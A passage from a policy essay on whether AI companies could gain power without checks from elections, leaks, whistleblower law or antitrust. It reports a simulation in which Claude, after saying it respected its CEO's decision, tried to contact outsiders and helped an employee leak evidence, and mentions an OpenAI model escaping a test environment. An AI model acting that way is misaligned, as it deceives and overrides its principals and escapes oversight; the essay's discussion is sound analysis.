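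Public First, a network that supports candidates who want stricter rules, was on the other side. Its political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta set up a separate super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to oppose state AI regulation, as CNN's Hadas Gold reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Counting seats in Congress is therefore a poor way to judge how Meta fared.

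The table gives the totals from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), written when two races involving Leading the Future were still too close to call.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

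Leading the Future's 85% success rate is poor evidence that its money worked, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would probably have won without it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays an analysis by The Intercept from shortly before the election, which found that the two biggest AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Where Leading the Future did take risks, most of its candidates lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

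The most surprising loser was Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, where Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. A super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into her race, as Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (2026). But 2026 was a very good year for Democrats, and she might have lost by more without the money, so her defeat doesn't show that it had no effect.

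Leading the Future's best-known victory is just as hard to interpret. Bores, the New York state legislator who wrote the state's AI safety law, lost his primary for a seat in Congress in June. But his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. He was also far from the front of a crowded field when the attacks began, and the attacks boosted his campaign, as Weigel noted in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (2025). He might have lost even if neither group had spent anything.

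Money probably matters more in primaries than in general elections, because fewer people vote and most know little about the candidates. Leading the Future seems to have thought so, and spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. In Texas it spent $1.4 million on four Republicans who all won or reached a runoff, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Some of them might have won anyway. In North Carolina, Laurie Buckhout won her primary with the group's help and then lost in November.

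Winning candidates also do not always do what their backers want. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. NDTV Profit also reports that Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the group's biggest beneficiaries, wants federal "guardrails" on AI.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections, about eight times as much as Leading the Future. Roughly $224 million of that went to helping Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races there. Musk has many interests besides AI, and Republicans might have done even worse without him. Still, the Texas results suggest that a rich man can't simply choose who governs.

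Election results may not show how political spending affects legislators who were never targeted. A legislator who watched the Bores race might decide not to sponsor an AI bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future was trying to intimidate legislators in this way. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thinks members of Congress will be much more afraid of voters, most of whom now expect AI to do more harm than good. Both kinds of fear probably exist, and the 2026 results cannot separate their effects.

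### How persuasive AI is

A company would need advertisements less if its own product could change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The researchers are mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The paper first appeared in June 2026, and a later version adds a follow-up survey.

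In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and the researchers told them to rely on giving information.

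| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at the debaters' speed and length. This cut the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

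In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of this had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on a new decision about donating.

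### From a changed mind to a changed law

To use this on an electorate, a company would first have to get voters to take part in the conversation. The researchers paid their participants to do so. If an AI company persuaded a tenth of all voters to have one such chat, with the same effect as in the experiment, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points on the 100-point scale. If the chats took place several months before the election, about 0.2 points would remain by election day.

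Those points measure agreement with a policy and do not translate directly into votes. Someone who becomes a little friendlier to light regulation of AI may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration. Opposing campaigns could use AI as well. A change in public opinion also affects policy only if politicians act on it. Party leaders decide which bills get a vote, committees rewrite them, and, judging by Gilens and Page's figures, even popular proposals often fail.

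A company could instead try to persuade legislators directly. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested members of the public, who, unlike legislators, had no staff to check the claims and no party to answer to. Legislators also hear from the other side before they vote. AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

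A single chat may be the wrong comparison, though, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. According to the study, the companies that build the systems could gain influence even if everyone had equal access to them, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists against richer opponents.

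In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restrictions on AI development and thinks they may use their own systems to win over the public. He cites a report that one AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics. A site like that probably works best while readers don't know who is paying for it, which gives an insider something to expose.

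### Stopping rules is easier than making them

Money and access are more likely to succeed when a company wants to block a law than when it wants to pass one. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A company that opposes a bill therefore needs only 41 senators who won't support it, or one committee chair who won't advance it. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman reminded supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes.

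The same rules work against the industry when it needs a new law. Congress has to act to override the states, and the companies could not get it to. They are in a strong position to prevent federal AI regulation but a much weaker one to remove existing state laws.

The evidence is strongest for access, because Kalla and Broockman tested it in an experiment. The case for blocking is also strong, but it rests mainly on how Congress works and how often proposals fail without support from the well-off, and it does not show how much of the blocking is due to money. The companies can also influence the agenda, since they have hundreds of lobbyists and know more about their technology than most officials do, but the evidence for this is less direct. There is little evidence that they can control decisions that voters watch closely, and the 2026 elections are evidence against it.

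Many decisions that matter to an AI company get little public attention. An agency can renew a contract or approve a product without a vote in Congress, and few people outside the industry will hear about it. Influence over such decisions could add up over the years, especially if the agency already depends on the company's systems. Barnett rates AI companies' political influence as reversible but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse.

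## Whether a conspiracy would leak

The argument from leaks is that even if each plotter is very reliable, the chance that somebody talks rises with the number of plotters and with every year they have to keep quiet. The argument holds only if the authorities or the public stop the plot once somebody has talked.

### Grimes's model

The best-known attempt to put numbers on this comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, require far more people than could keep a secret. Suppose that *N* people know the secret and each has a probability *p* of exposing it in any given year. The chance that they all stay quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them doesn't is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes uses this as the average number of exposures per year and assumes that exposures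 happen independently and at random. The chance that the secret is out by year *t* is then

1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals that insiders had exposed. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun revealed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed black men with syphilis for decades without properly treating them. Frederic Whitehurst revealed unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved the formula for *p*.

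| Scandal | People counted as knowing | Years to exposure | Estimated *p*, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes deliberately used high headcounts. For PRISM, he counted the whole staff of the NSA, although most of them probably knew nothing about it. A larger group makes each member seem less likely to leak, so his estimates of *p* are low and make conspiracies look easier to keep secret.

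If 1,000 people at an AI company share a secret and each has a 4.09 in a million chance (*p*) of exposing it in a given year, the chance that somebody talks that year is about 0.41%. Over five years, the expected number of exposures is 0.0204, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.0204), or about 2%. By this estimate, sceptics should rely very little on leaks to expose a conspiracy.

But AI companies are probably much leakier than the NSA. Reporters often learn the companies' unpublished revenue from unnamed sources. AI staff have also written open letters and asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate their employer, according to Brookings' *Researchers United?*. There seems to be no count of leaks per employee, so the last column below assumes that one person in a thousand talks each year.

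| People who know | Exposed within 5 years, *p* = 4.09 in a million | *p* = 245 in a million | *p* = 1,000 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% | 96% |

For a group of 1,000, the model can therefore support almost any conclusion, depending on a number that nobody has measured well. Past leaks about revenue may not be much of a guide either. People who gossip about sales might keep quiet about a crime they had taken part in, or be far more eager to report it.

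### Problems with the model

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, noticed that in one of Grimes's graphs the chance that a secret had already come out fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equation. The correction doesn't affect the examples above, because they keep the number of people constant. The formula also allows at most one expected exposure a year, so even if a million people knew and all of them talked, it would give only a 63% chance of exposure in the first year.

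The headcounts are a bigger problem. Robbins suggests that only hundreds of people, or even tens, may have known about PRISM. If the number was 300, *p* would be 100 times higher. This error largely cancels out if one counts an AI company's people just as broadly, including caterers, but not if one counts only the few who would know about a hidden plot and still uses the low *p*.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only conspiracies that were exposed. Nobody can count the ones that stayed secret, and leaving them out makes people seem more likely to leak secrets than they are. Grimes accepted that this bias was possible. He thought his high estimates of how many people were involved more than offset it, but there is no way to check whether they did.

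Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee secret lasted 40 years, counting from 1932, when the doctors began deceiving the men, and that this one precedent refutes the model. But with 6,700 people and Grimes's lowest *p*, the model gives a secret about a one in three chance of lasting 40 years, so one such case is unsurprising and doesn't refute it.

Hagen's most damaging objection is that a single leak may not be enough. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, a technician called Mark Klein said that the telephone company AT&T was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm without much success. Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Whitehurst's superiors ignored him, and he lost his job before he was vindicated. A plot needs to stay secret only until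 it succeeds, so a leak may not stop it if people take years to believe the leaker.

The argument still has some force against a coup. A plot that needs hundreds of people for several years runs a serious risk of exposure unless *p* is close to Grimes's lowest figures. The risk is much smaller if the plot needs only ten people or takes only a few months.

### When there is nothing to leak

Lawful accumulation of power involves no plot to expose. Stock-market filings, lobbying records and the names of the biggest super PAC donors are already public. If an employee told a reporter that the company had won a large government contract, the company may already have announced it. Even if *p* in Grimes's model were 1, making exposure certain, exposure would not stop anything, because it would not reveal a crime.

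The argument from leaks fails here, at least in its usual form, because the public may have the information and not be alarmed by it. The Tuskegee study illustrates this, although Grimes used it as an example of a secret. The men did not know what was being done to them, but the researchers published their findings in medical journals throughout. According to Hagen, a group of black professionals, some of whom worked for the Public Health Service, sent an editorial condemning the study to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and nothing happened. Buxtun tried repeatedly before he got anyone's attention in 1972.

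An insider can therefore be useful even when the facts are already published, by explaining what they mean and persuading a journalist to care. This would be harder with a company's growing power. The Tuskegee study had identifiable victims, and most people who heard about it could see it was wrong. A rise in market share from 30% to 35% has no such victims and looks much like the rise before it.

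The public can also become alarmed without insiders revealing anything. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of American voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. That alarm may lead to action against the companies, but it does not support the argument that a conspiracy would leak, since these voters were not reacting to an exposed plot.

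Openness might even help a company a little, because the company can tell its critics that it has nothing to hide. But its disclosures also give them most of their evidence, so it would be an exaggeration to say that openness helps the company overall.

### What a leak could still reveal

A lawful company still has secrets that could matter a great deal, including its intentions. Suppose a chief executive writes to a colleague that once a ministry depends on the company's models, no minister will dare to regulate it. Writing this is not a crime, but if the message leaked, people would see the contract differently, and the ministry might look for a second supplier. However, there will be no such message to leak if the executive only wants next year's contracts, or has larger aims but is too cautious to write them down.

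Leaks can also reveal lawful conduct that embarrasses a company. In 2024, for example, the press reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million at stake. OpenAI backed down after the coverage. A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements silenced them and that whistleblower laws did not cover risks that were still legal.

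This is good evidence that exposure can change a company's behaviour even without a prosecution. But OpenAI gave up only a contract term. It kept the customers and computing power on which its influence depends, and its revenue has since grown enormously. The case also suggests that the public record of dissent is incomplete. Kokotajlo was willing to risk most of his wealth, but an unknown number of others may have had criticisms and signed anyway.

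The most important thing left to leak is probably what a company's best AI can do. A company may keep its strongest system for its own use, which is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies have growing reasons to do this, partly because a system that speeds up AI research is worth more to its owner if competitors can't use it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues worry that companies could accumulate power this way without anyone outside noticing. An employee who revealed that the internal system was years ahead of anything on sale would give competitors and officials information they badly needed, even though it wouldn't be evidence of a crime.

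That would be a limited check on the lawful route. A company that gains power mainly by selling its models has to show customers what the models can do. The secret matters most if the company stops selling its best systems or uses them to plan its lobbying and investments.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California's general whistleblower law would not stop a company from punishing an employee who reports lawful conduct, because it covers only reports of what the employee reasonably believes to be a breach of the law. SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, does protect some reports of lawful conduct. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents are protected when they report a "catastrophic risk", even if the company has broken no law.

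SB 53 therefore protects some reports of lawful conduct, but hardly any that concern a company's power. The statutory definition in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a particular kind, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A government's growing dependence on one supplier doesn't meet this definition.

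The law also limits whom employees may tell. The text on FindLaw lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority to address the problem, but not journalists. This is a serious limitation if public alarm is what is missing, especially since the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, as the Institute for Law & AI points out.

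SB 53 is more useful against broken promises. AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially misleading statements about those risks. Any employee can report a breach. A company that quietly abandons its published safety plan is therefore breaking the law, which might not have been true before. The law would not cover a promise to stay out of politics or to share profits.

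Even a legally protected employee takes a risk by speaking up. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove what the real reason was. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove for the employees it covers. If they show that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit.

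Congress has not passed an equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

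Grassley's bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues show why this matters with a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might not have been protected, because the laws that cover private-sector workers mostly concern particular kinds of wrongdoing.

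An employee could argue under the bill, though not under SB 53, that the army's dependence on a single AI company endangers national security. But a court could easily decide that this danger was too general to count as "specific", and few people would risk their careers on that argument.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive comes closer to covering lawful conduct because it treats acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as breaches, even if they appear to comply with it. The directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, including competition. It could help someone who reports a clever way around competition law, but not someone whose company had grown powerful in ways that no rule was meant to prevent.

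### Fewer people to talk

Grimes concluded that real conspiracies probably stay secret because few people know about them, not because their members are unusually discreet. Automation could make small groups much more capable, so fewer people might need to know. If each informed person has a one in a thousand chance of talking each year, replacing 100 informed employees with ten cuts the chance of exposure within five years from about 39% to 5%. The true fall might be larger, because the ten who remain would probably be senior people with large shareholdings and close ties to the chief executive.

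Once a company has also automated its safety testing and incident reports, only a few executives might know how capable its internal systems are or what it uses them for, even if nobody planned the automation as a way of keeping secrets. The automation removes many of the people who could have revealed hidden capabilities or intentions, though it makes little difference to contracts and donations that are already public.

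Researchers would also lose the bargaining power that makes it safer for them to speak. Brookings quotes an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. An employer will hesitate to punish someone so hard to replace, but not if AI can do the job. This change may not begin soon, because while AI makes researchers more productive without replacing them, a company may want to hire more of them, and there would be more potential leakers.

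### Whether AI systems would report wrongdoing

The AI systems that replace these employees might report misconduct themselves. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 act as an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team. Its instructions included doing the right thing "even when it's hard". It found conflicting results in the safety tests of a forthcoming model and emailed a simulated Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who replied that he had decided to go ahead. Claude told him it respected his decision, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it.

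This shows that a current model can act as a whistleblower, but not how often it would do so in a real company. The researchers built the scenario to tempt the model into whistleblowing, and Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that one can design such a test to produce a particular result. Claude also needed a junior employee to receive the evidence, and a fully automated company would have no such employee.

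Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned and said researchers should find ways to reduce it. Its concern is reasonable, since an AI that leaks documents whenever it disagrees with its employer could do great harm if it misunderstood what it saw. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, also asked who would be accountable for such a leak. But if companies train this behaviour out of their models, automation will remove human whistleblowers and put nothing in their place. A government could require companies to let their AI systems report certain kinds of misconduct to an official body, which would be safer than leaving each model to decide whom to tell.

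Even that would do little about lawful accumulation of power. Claude had seen a failed safety test and an apparent cover-up. An AI system that drafts a government contract one day and a lobbying letter the next sees only ordinary work, and requiring it to report ordinary work would send the official body more reports than it could handle.

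## Whether the law would punish it

The argument from punishment is that insiders have too much to lose. A plotter could go to prison, a company that harms people could face ruinous lawsuits, and a director who misuses the company breaches a duty to its shareholders.

Anyone who plans a coup risks prison. Seditious conspiracy, which includes plotting to overthrow the US government by force, carries a sentence of up to 20 years. But a plotter who wins controls the prosecutors, so the threat deters only people who think they might fail. It also depends on who governs afterwards. Stewart Rhodes, the founder of the Oath Keepers militia, was sentenced to 18 years for his part in the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. He left prison in January 2025, when Donald Trump commuted his sentence.

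Lawsuits have a narrower use, because a plaintiff needs an injury. Someone can sue over a death, a theft or a broken contract, but not because a company has become too influential. Legislators may also reduce some of this liability in exchange for oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that AI developers who submit to inspection by certified private bodies get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That might be worthwhile for safety, but the threat of lawsuits would then deter the company less.

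Fiduciary duties may even encourage a company to gain power. They require directors to act with care and loyalty, mainly toward the company and its shareholders. A board that turned down a profitable government contract because it would make the company too powerful would find its decision harder to justify than a board that signed it, although a court would probably not interfere with either decision.

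Criminal law cannot, by definition, stop a company from accumulating power lawfully. This limit matters in the United States because the law there permits many of the ways a company can gain power.

### Monopoly

Section 2 of the Sherman Act (1890), the central American antitrust law, makes it illegal to monopolise a market but not to have a monopoly. The Supreme Court gave the standard test in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966). A plaintiff must show that a company has monopoly power in a particular market, and that it wilfully acquired or maintained this power instead of growing through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". *Competition and Monopoly*, a Justice Department report withdrawn in 2009 but still useful on the older cases, traces this distinction to the Standard Oil case of 1911. Judge Learned Hand defended it in the Alcoa case of 1945, writing that a successful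 competitor "must not be turned upon when he wins".

The Supreme Court went further in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). According to WilmerHale's *Antitrust Update* (2004), the Court described monopoly prices as both legal and an important part of the free market, because the hope of charging them encourages people to take risks. An AI company that became the only serious supplier by building the best model could therefore charge whatever its customers would pay.

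*Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Trinko* (2004) also bears on whether an AI company must give competitors access to its model. Verizon had failed to give competitors the access to its telephone network that a telecommunications law required, and a customer of one of those competitors sued under the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because companies have no general duty to help their competitors. One of the few exceptions comes from a case in which the owner of three of Aspen's four ski areas had long sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth, then stopped, apparently giving up short-term profit to hurt its smaller competitor. An AI company might fall under this exception if it had sold a start-up access to its model for years, then cut the start-up off at a loss to itself in order to destroy it. But the Court put the Aspen case at or near the outer limit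 of what Section 2 covers.

In the same ruling, the justices thought antitrust suits added little where a regulator was already policing competition, as two regulators were in Verizon's case. An AI company might therefore face less antitrust risk after Congress created a regulator for its industry, though probably not if the regulator dealt only with safety.

The first half of the *Grinnell* test may be an even bigger obstacle. Hand thought 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough. An AI company could supply a third of the private sector and most of the army without having a monopoly in any market a court would recognise. The law also covers attempts to monopolise, but a plaintiff must then prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success.

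Meta won its case at this first stage. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in 2020 to make the company sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to show that Meta had monopoly power now, regardless of whether it had in the past. He found that the FTC had not shown this, because TikTok and YouTube were competing for the same users. An AI company could use the same defence whenever the technical lead had recently changed hands. The defence would often be true, in which case the company would have less power than its critics feared.

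### What happened when Google lost

Google's two monopoly cases are a better test of whether the law takes power away from a company that breaks it, because Google lost both. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in online search. The government asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025 and told Google to share some of its data and search results with competitors, according to a Justice Department filing. He also banned exclusive distribution contracts for six years, including those for Google's AI app, Gemini, as MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* reports.

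AI was part of the reason for this restraint. "The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Dodges Chrome Sale in Antitrust Case Ruling; Shares Soar*. New competitors such as OpenAI had made it less clear that Google would keep its position without a breakup. Both sides have appealed.

The other case concerned the technology that places ads on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised two markets, partly by tying its ad exchange to the software that websites use to sell ad space. In September 2026 she, too, refused to order a sale. A plaintiff who wants a breakup must show a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, which is harder than proving the conduct was illegal. According to the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in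 Google Ad Tech Case*, the government had not shown this, because lawful factors had also helped build the monopoly.

This requirement would protect a mostly lawful company even after a court had found it guilty. If a company gained nine-tenths of its position by making better models and a tenth through illegal contracts, a judge could ban the contracts and leave its position intact. That is fair to the company, since a breakup would also take away what it had earned. But it means that a company caught in a single breach need not lose much of its power.

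Digiday reports that Brinkema also doubted there was a credible buyer for the exchange and noted how fast the market was changing. The National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case* quotes her calling a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky". A judge would probably have similar doubts about splitting an AI company whose models ran inside thousands of businesses and several ministries, because a breakup could do more harm to customers who depended heavily on the company.

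The judge imposed six years of rules on how Google runs the exchange, and a monitor who can inspect its source code, instead of ordering a sale. The government had asked for 15 years, according to the Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds*. The rules could still do some good. The plaintiffs' own expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing policies would cut its fee from 20% to about 16.6%. But the government warned that Google could keep manipulating its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", as Boston 25 News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* reports. A monitor would find it even harder to detect an AI adviser slightly favouring its maker.

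The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45% in the year after the search ruling, making its shareholders $1.3 trillion richer. Most of the rise is probably due to enthusiasm about AI. Still, two findings of illegal monopoly did not stop the company from growing, and Google kept both its browser and its ad exchange.

### Mergers

The Clayton Act of 1914 is better suited to dealing with lawful accumulation. Section 7 forbids a company from acquiring another if the deal may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The government has to prove only that the purchase is likely to do this harm, not that the company committed a crime, had a bad motive or already held a monopoly. Companies must also report large deals in advance and wait before completing them, which gives officials a set period in which to act.

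In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court presumed a merger illegal because it would give one bank at least 30% of its market and make the market much more concentrated. In the Apex AI story, a merger gives one company 60% of the computing power behind American AI. If a court treated this computing power as a market, the government could challenge the merger under a law more than a century old. The story's president has a legal case but drops it for other reasons.

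A company can avoid merger review by growing without buying anyone, and it can get much of what it wants from a competitor without a conventional takeover. In 2024, Microsoft paid the AI start-up Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its technology, and hired most of its staff, including two of its founders. Authorities can treat such a deal as a merger, as Britain's did before clearing this one, but they first have to argue that it counts as one.

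A purchase is also hard to judge before anyone knows what it will lead to. Google bought DoubleClick in 2008 and Admeld in 2011, and both became part of the advertising business that Brinkema later found to be an illegal monopoly. Even with hindsight, she did not find either purchase anticompetitive on its own.

### Political spending and lobbying

American law restricts the political use of money even less than it restricts monopoly. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court held that companies may spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates. Companies still may not donate directly to federal candidates, and federal contractors may not donate to super PACs either. But a contractor's executives can donate their own money, so that further ban does little to restrain a company whose leaders are billionaires.

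In June 2026, the Supreme Court voted six to three in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (*NRSC v. FEC*) to strike down another restriction, the federal limits on how much a political party could spend in coordination with its own candidates. For a Senate race, the limits had ranged from $130,600 to about $4.07 million, depending on the state. Justice Elena Kagan objected in her dissent that donors could now get around the $7,000 cap on gifts to a candidate. According to Rock Fusco & Connelly's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Law That Limits Coordinated Spending*, she pointed out that a donor could give a party up to $500,000 to cover a candidate's expenses. The majority thought that disclosure rules, and existing rules against directing a gift through a party to a particular candidate, were enough to prevent this.

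The direct effect on AI companies is probably small. Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't change the limits on individual gifts or companies' freedom to fund outside groups. Half a million dollars is also a small sum to a donor who can already give $50 million to a super PAC.

The Court repeated that the government may limit campaign money only to prevent corruption or its appearance, and that corruption here means *quid pro quo*, an exchange of money for an official favour. Congress therefore cannot cap a company's spending merely because the company has become too powerful. Legislators could stop lawful accumulation at this step only if the Court changed its mind or the country amended the Constitution.

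Bribery is still a crime, but the Supreme Court has defined it narrowly. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it overturned the conviction of a former governor of Virginia who had accepted more than $175,000 in gifts and loans from a businessman. The Court held that setting up a meeting or hosting an event is not, on its own, an "official act". An executive who gets such meetings by donating openly to campaigns faces even less legal risk. The kind of access Kalla and Broockman measured is therefore legal.

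The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from 1961 and 1965, protects lobbying from antitrust law. In the first case, railway companies had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers, and had hired a publicity firm whose material seemed to come from independent groups. The Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply. Competitors may jointly lobby for a law even if their purpose is to destroy another business. The main exception is sham lobbying or litigation, such as a series of baseless lawsuits meant to tie up a competitor in court regardless of the verdict.

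AI companies could jointly lobby for a licensing scheme that small competitors could not afford, and antitrust law would not apply to either the campaign or the resulting statute. This exemption exists for a good reason, because citizens must be able to petition their government without fear of a lawsuit from those who would lose out. Laws on bribery, fraud and lobbying disclosure still apply.

### What the EU does differently

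In the EU, a company can acquire legal duties by becoming large. Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can name a company a "gatekeeper" if it has a market value of at least €75 billion and runs a service, such as a search engine or an operating system, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A gatekeeper must then follow a list of rules, including a ban on favouring its own products in rankings. The Commission does not have to prove that the company abused a monopoly.

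The table shows the maximum fines for a company with worldwide revenue of $81 billion, Anthropic's annualised figure in October 2026.

| EU law | What brings a company under it | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide revenue | On $81 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| General competition law | Abusing a dominant position | 10% | $8.1 billion |
| Digital Markets Act | Size and number of users | 10%, or 20% for repeat offences | $8.1 billion, or $16.2 billion |
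| Digital Services Act, strictest duties | A platform or search engine with 45 million monthly users | 6% | $4.9 billion |
| AI Act | Offering a general-purpose AI model | 3% | $2.4 billion |

Even general competition law goes further in the EU than in the United States. A dominant company can break EU law by charging unfairly high prices, whereas high prices alone are legal in the United States under *Trinko*.

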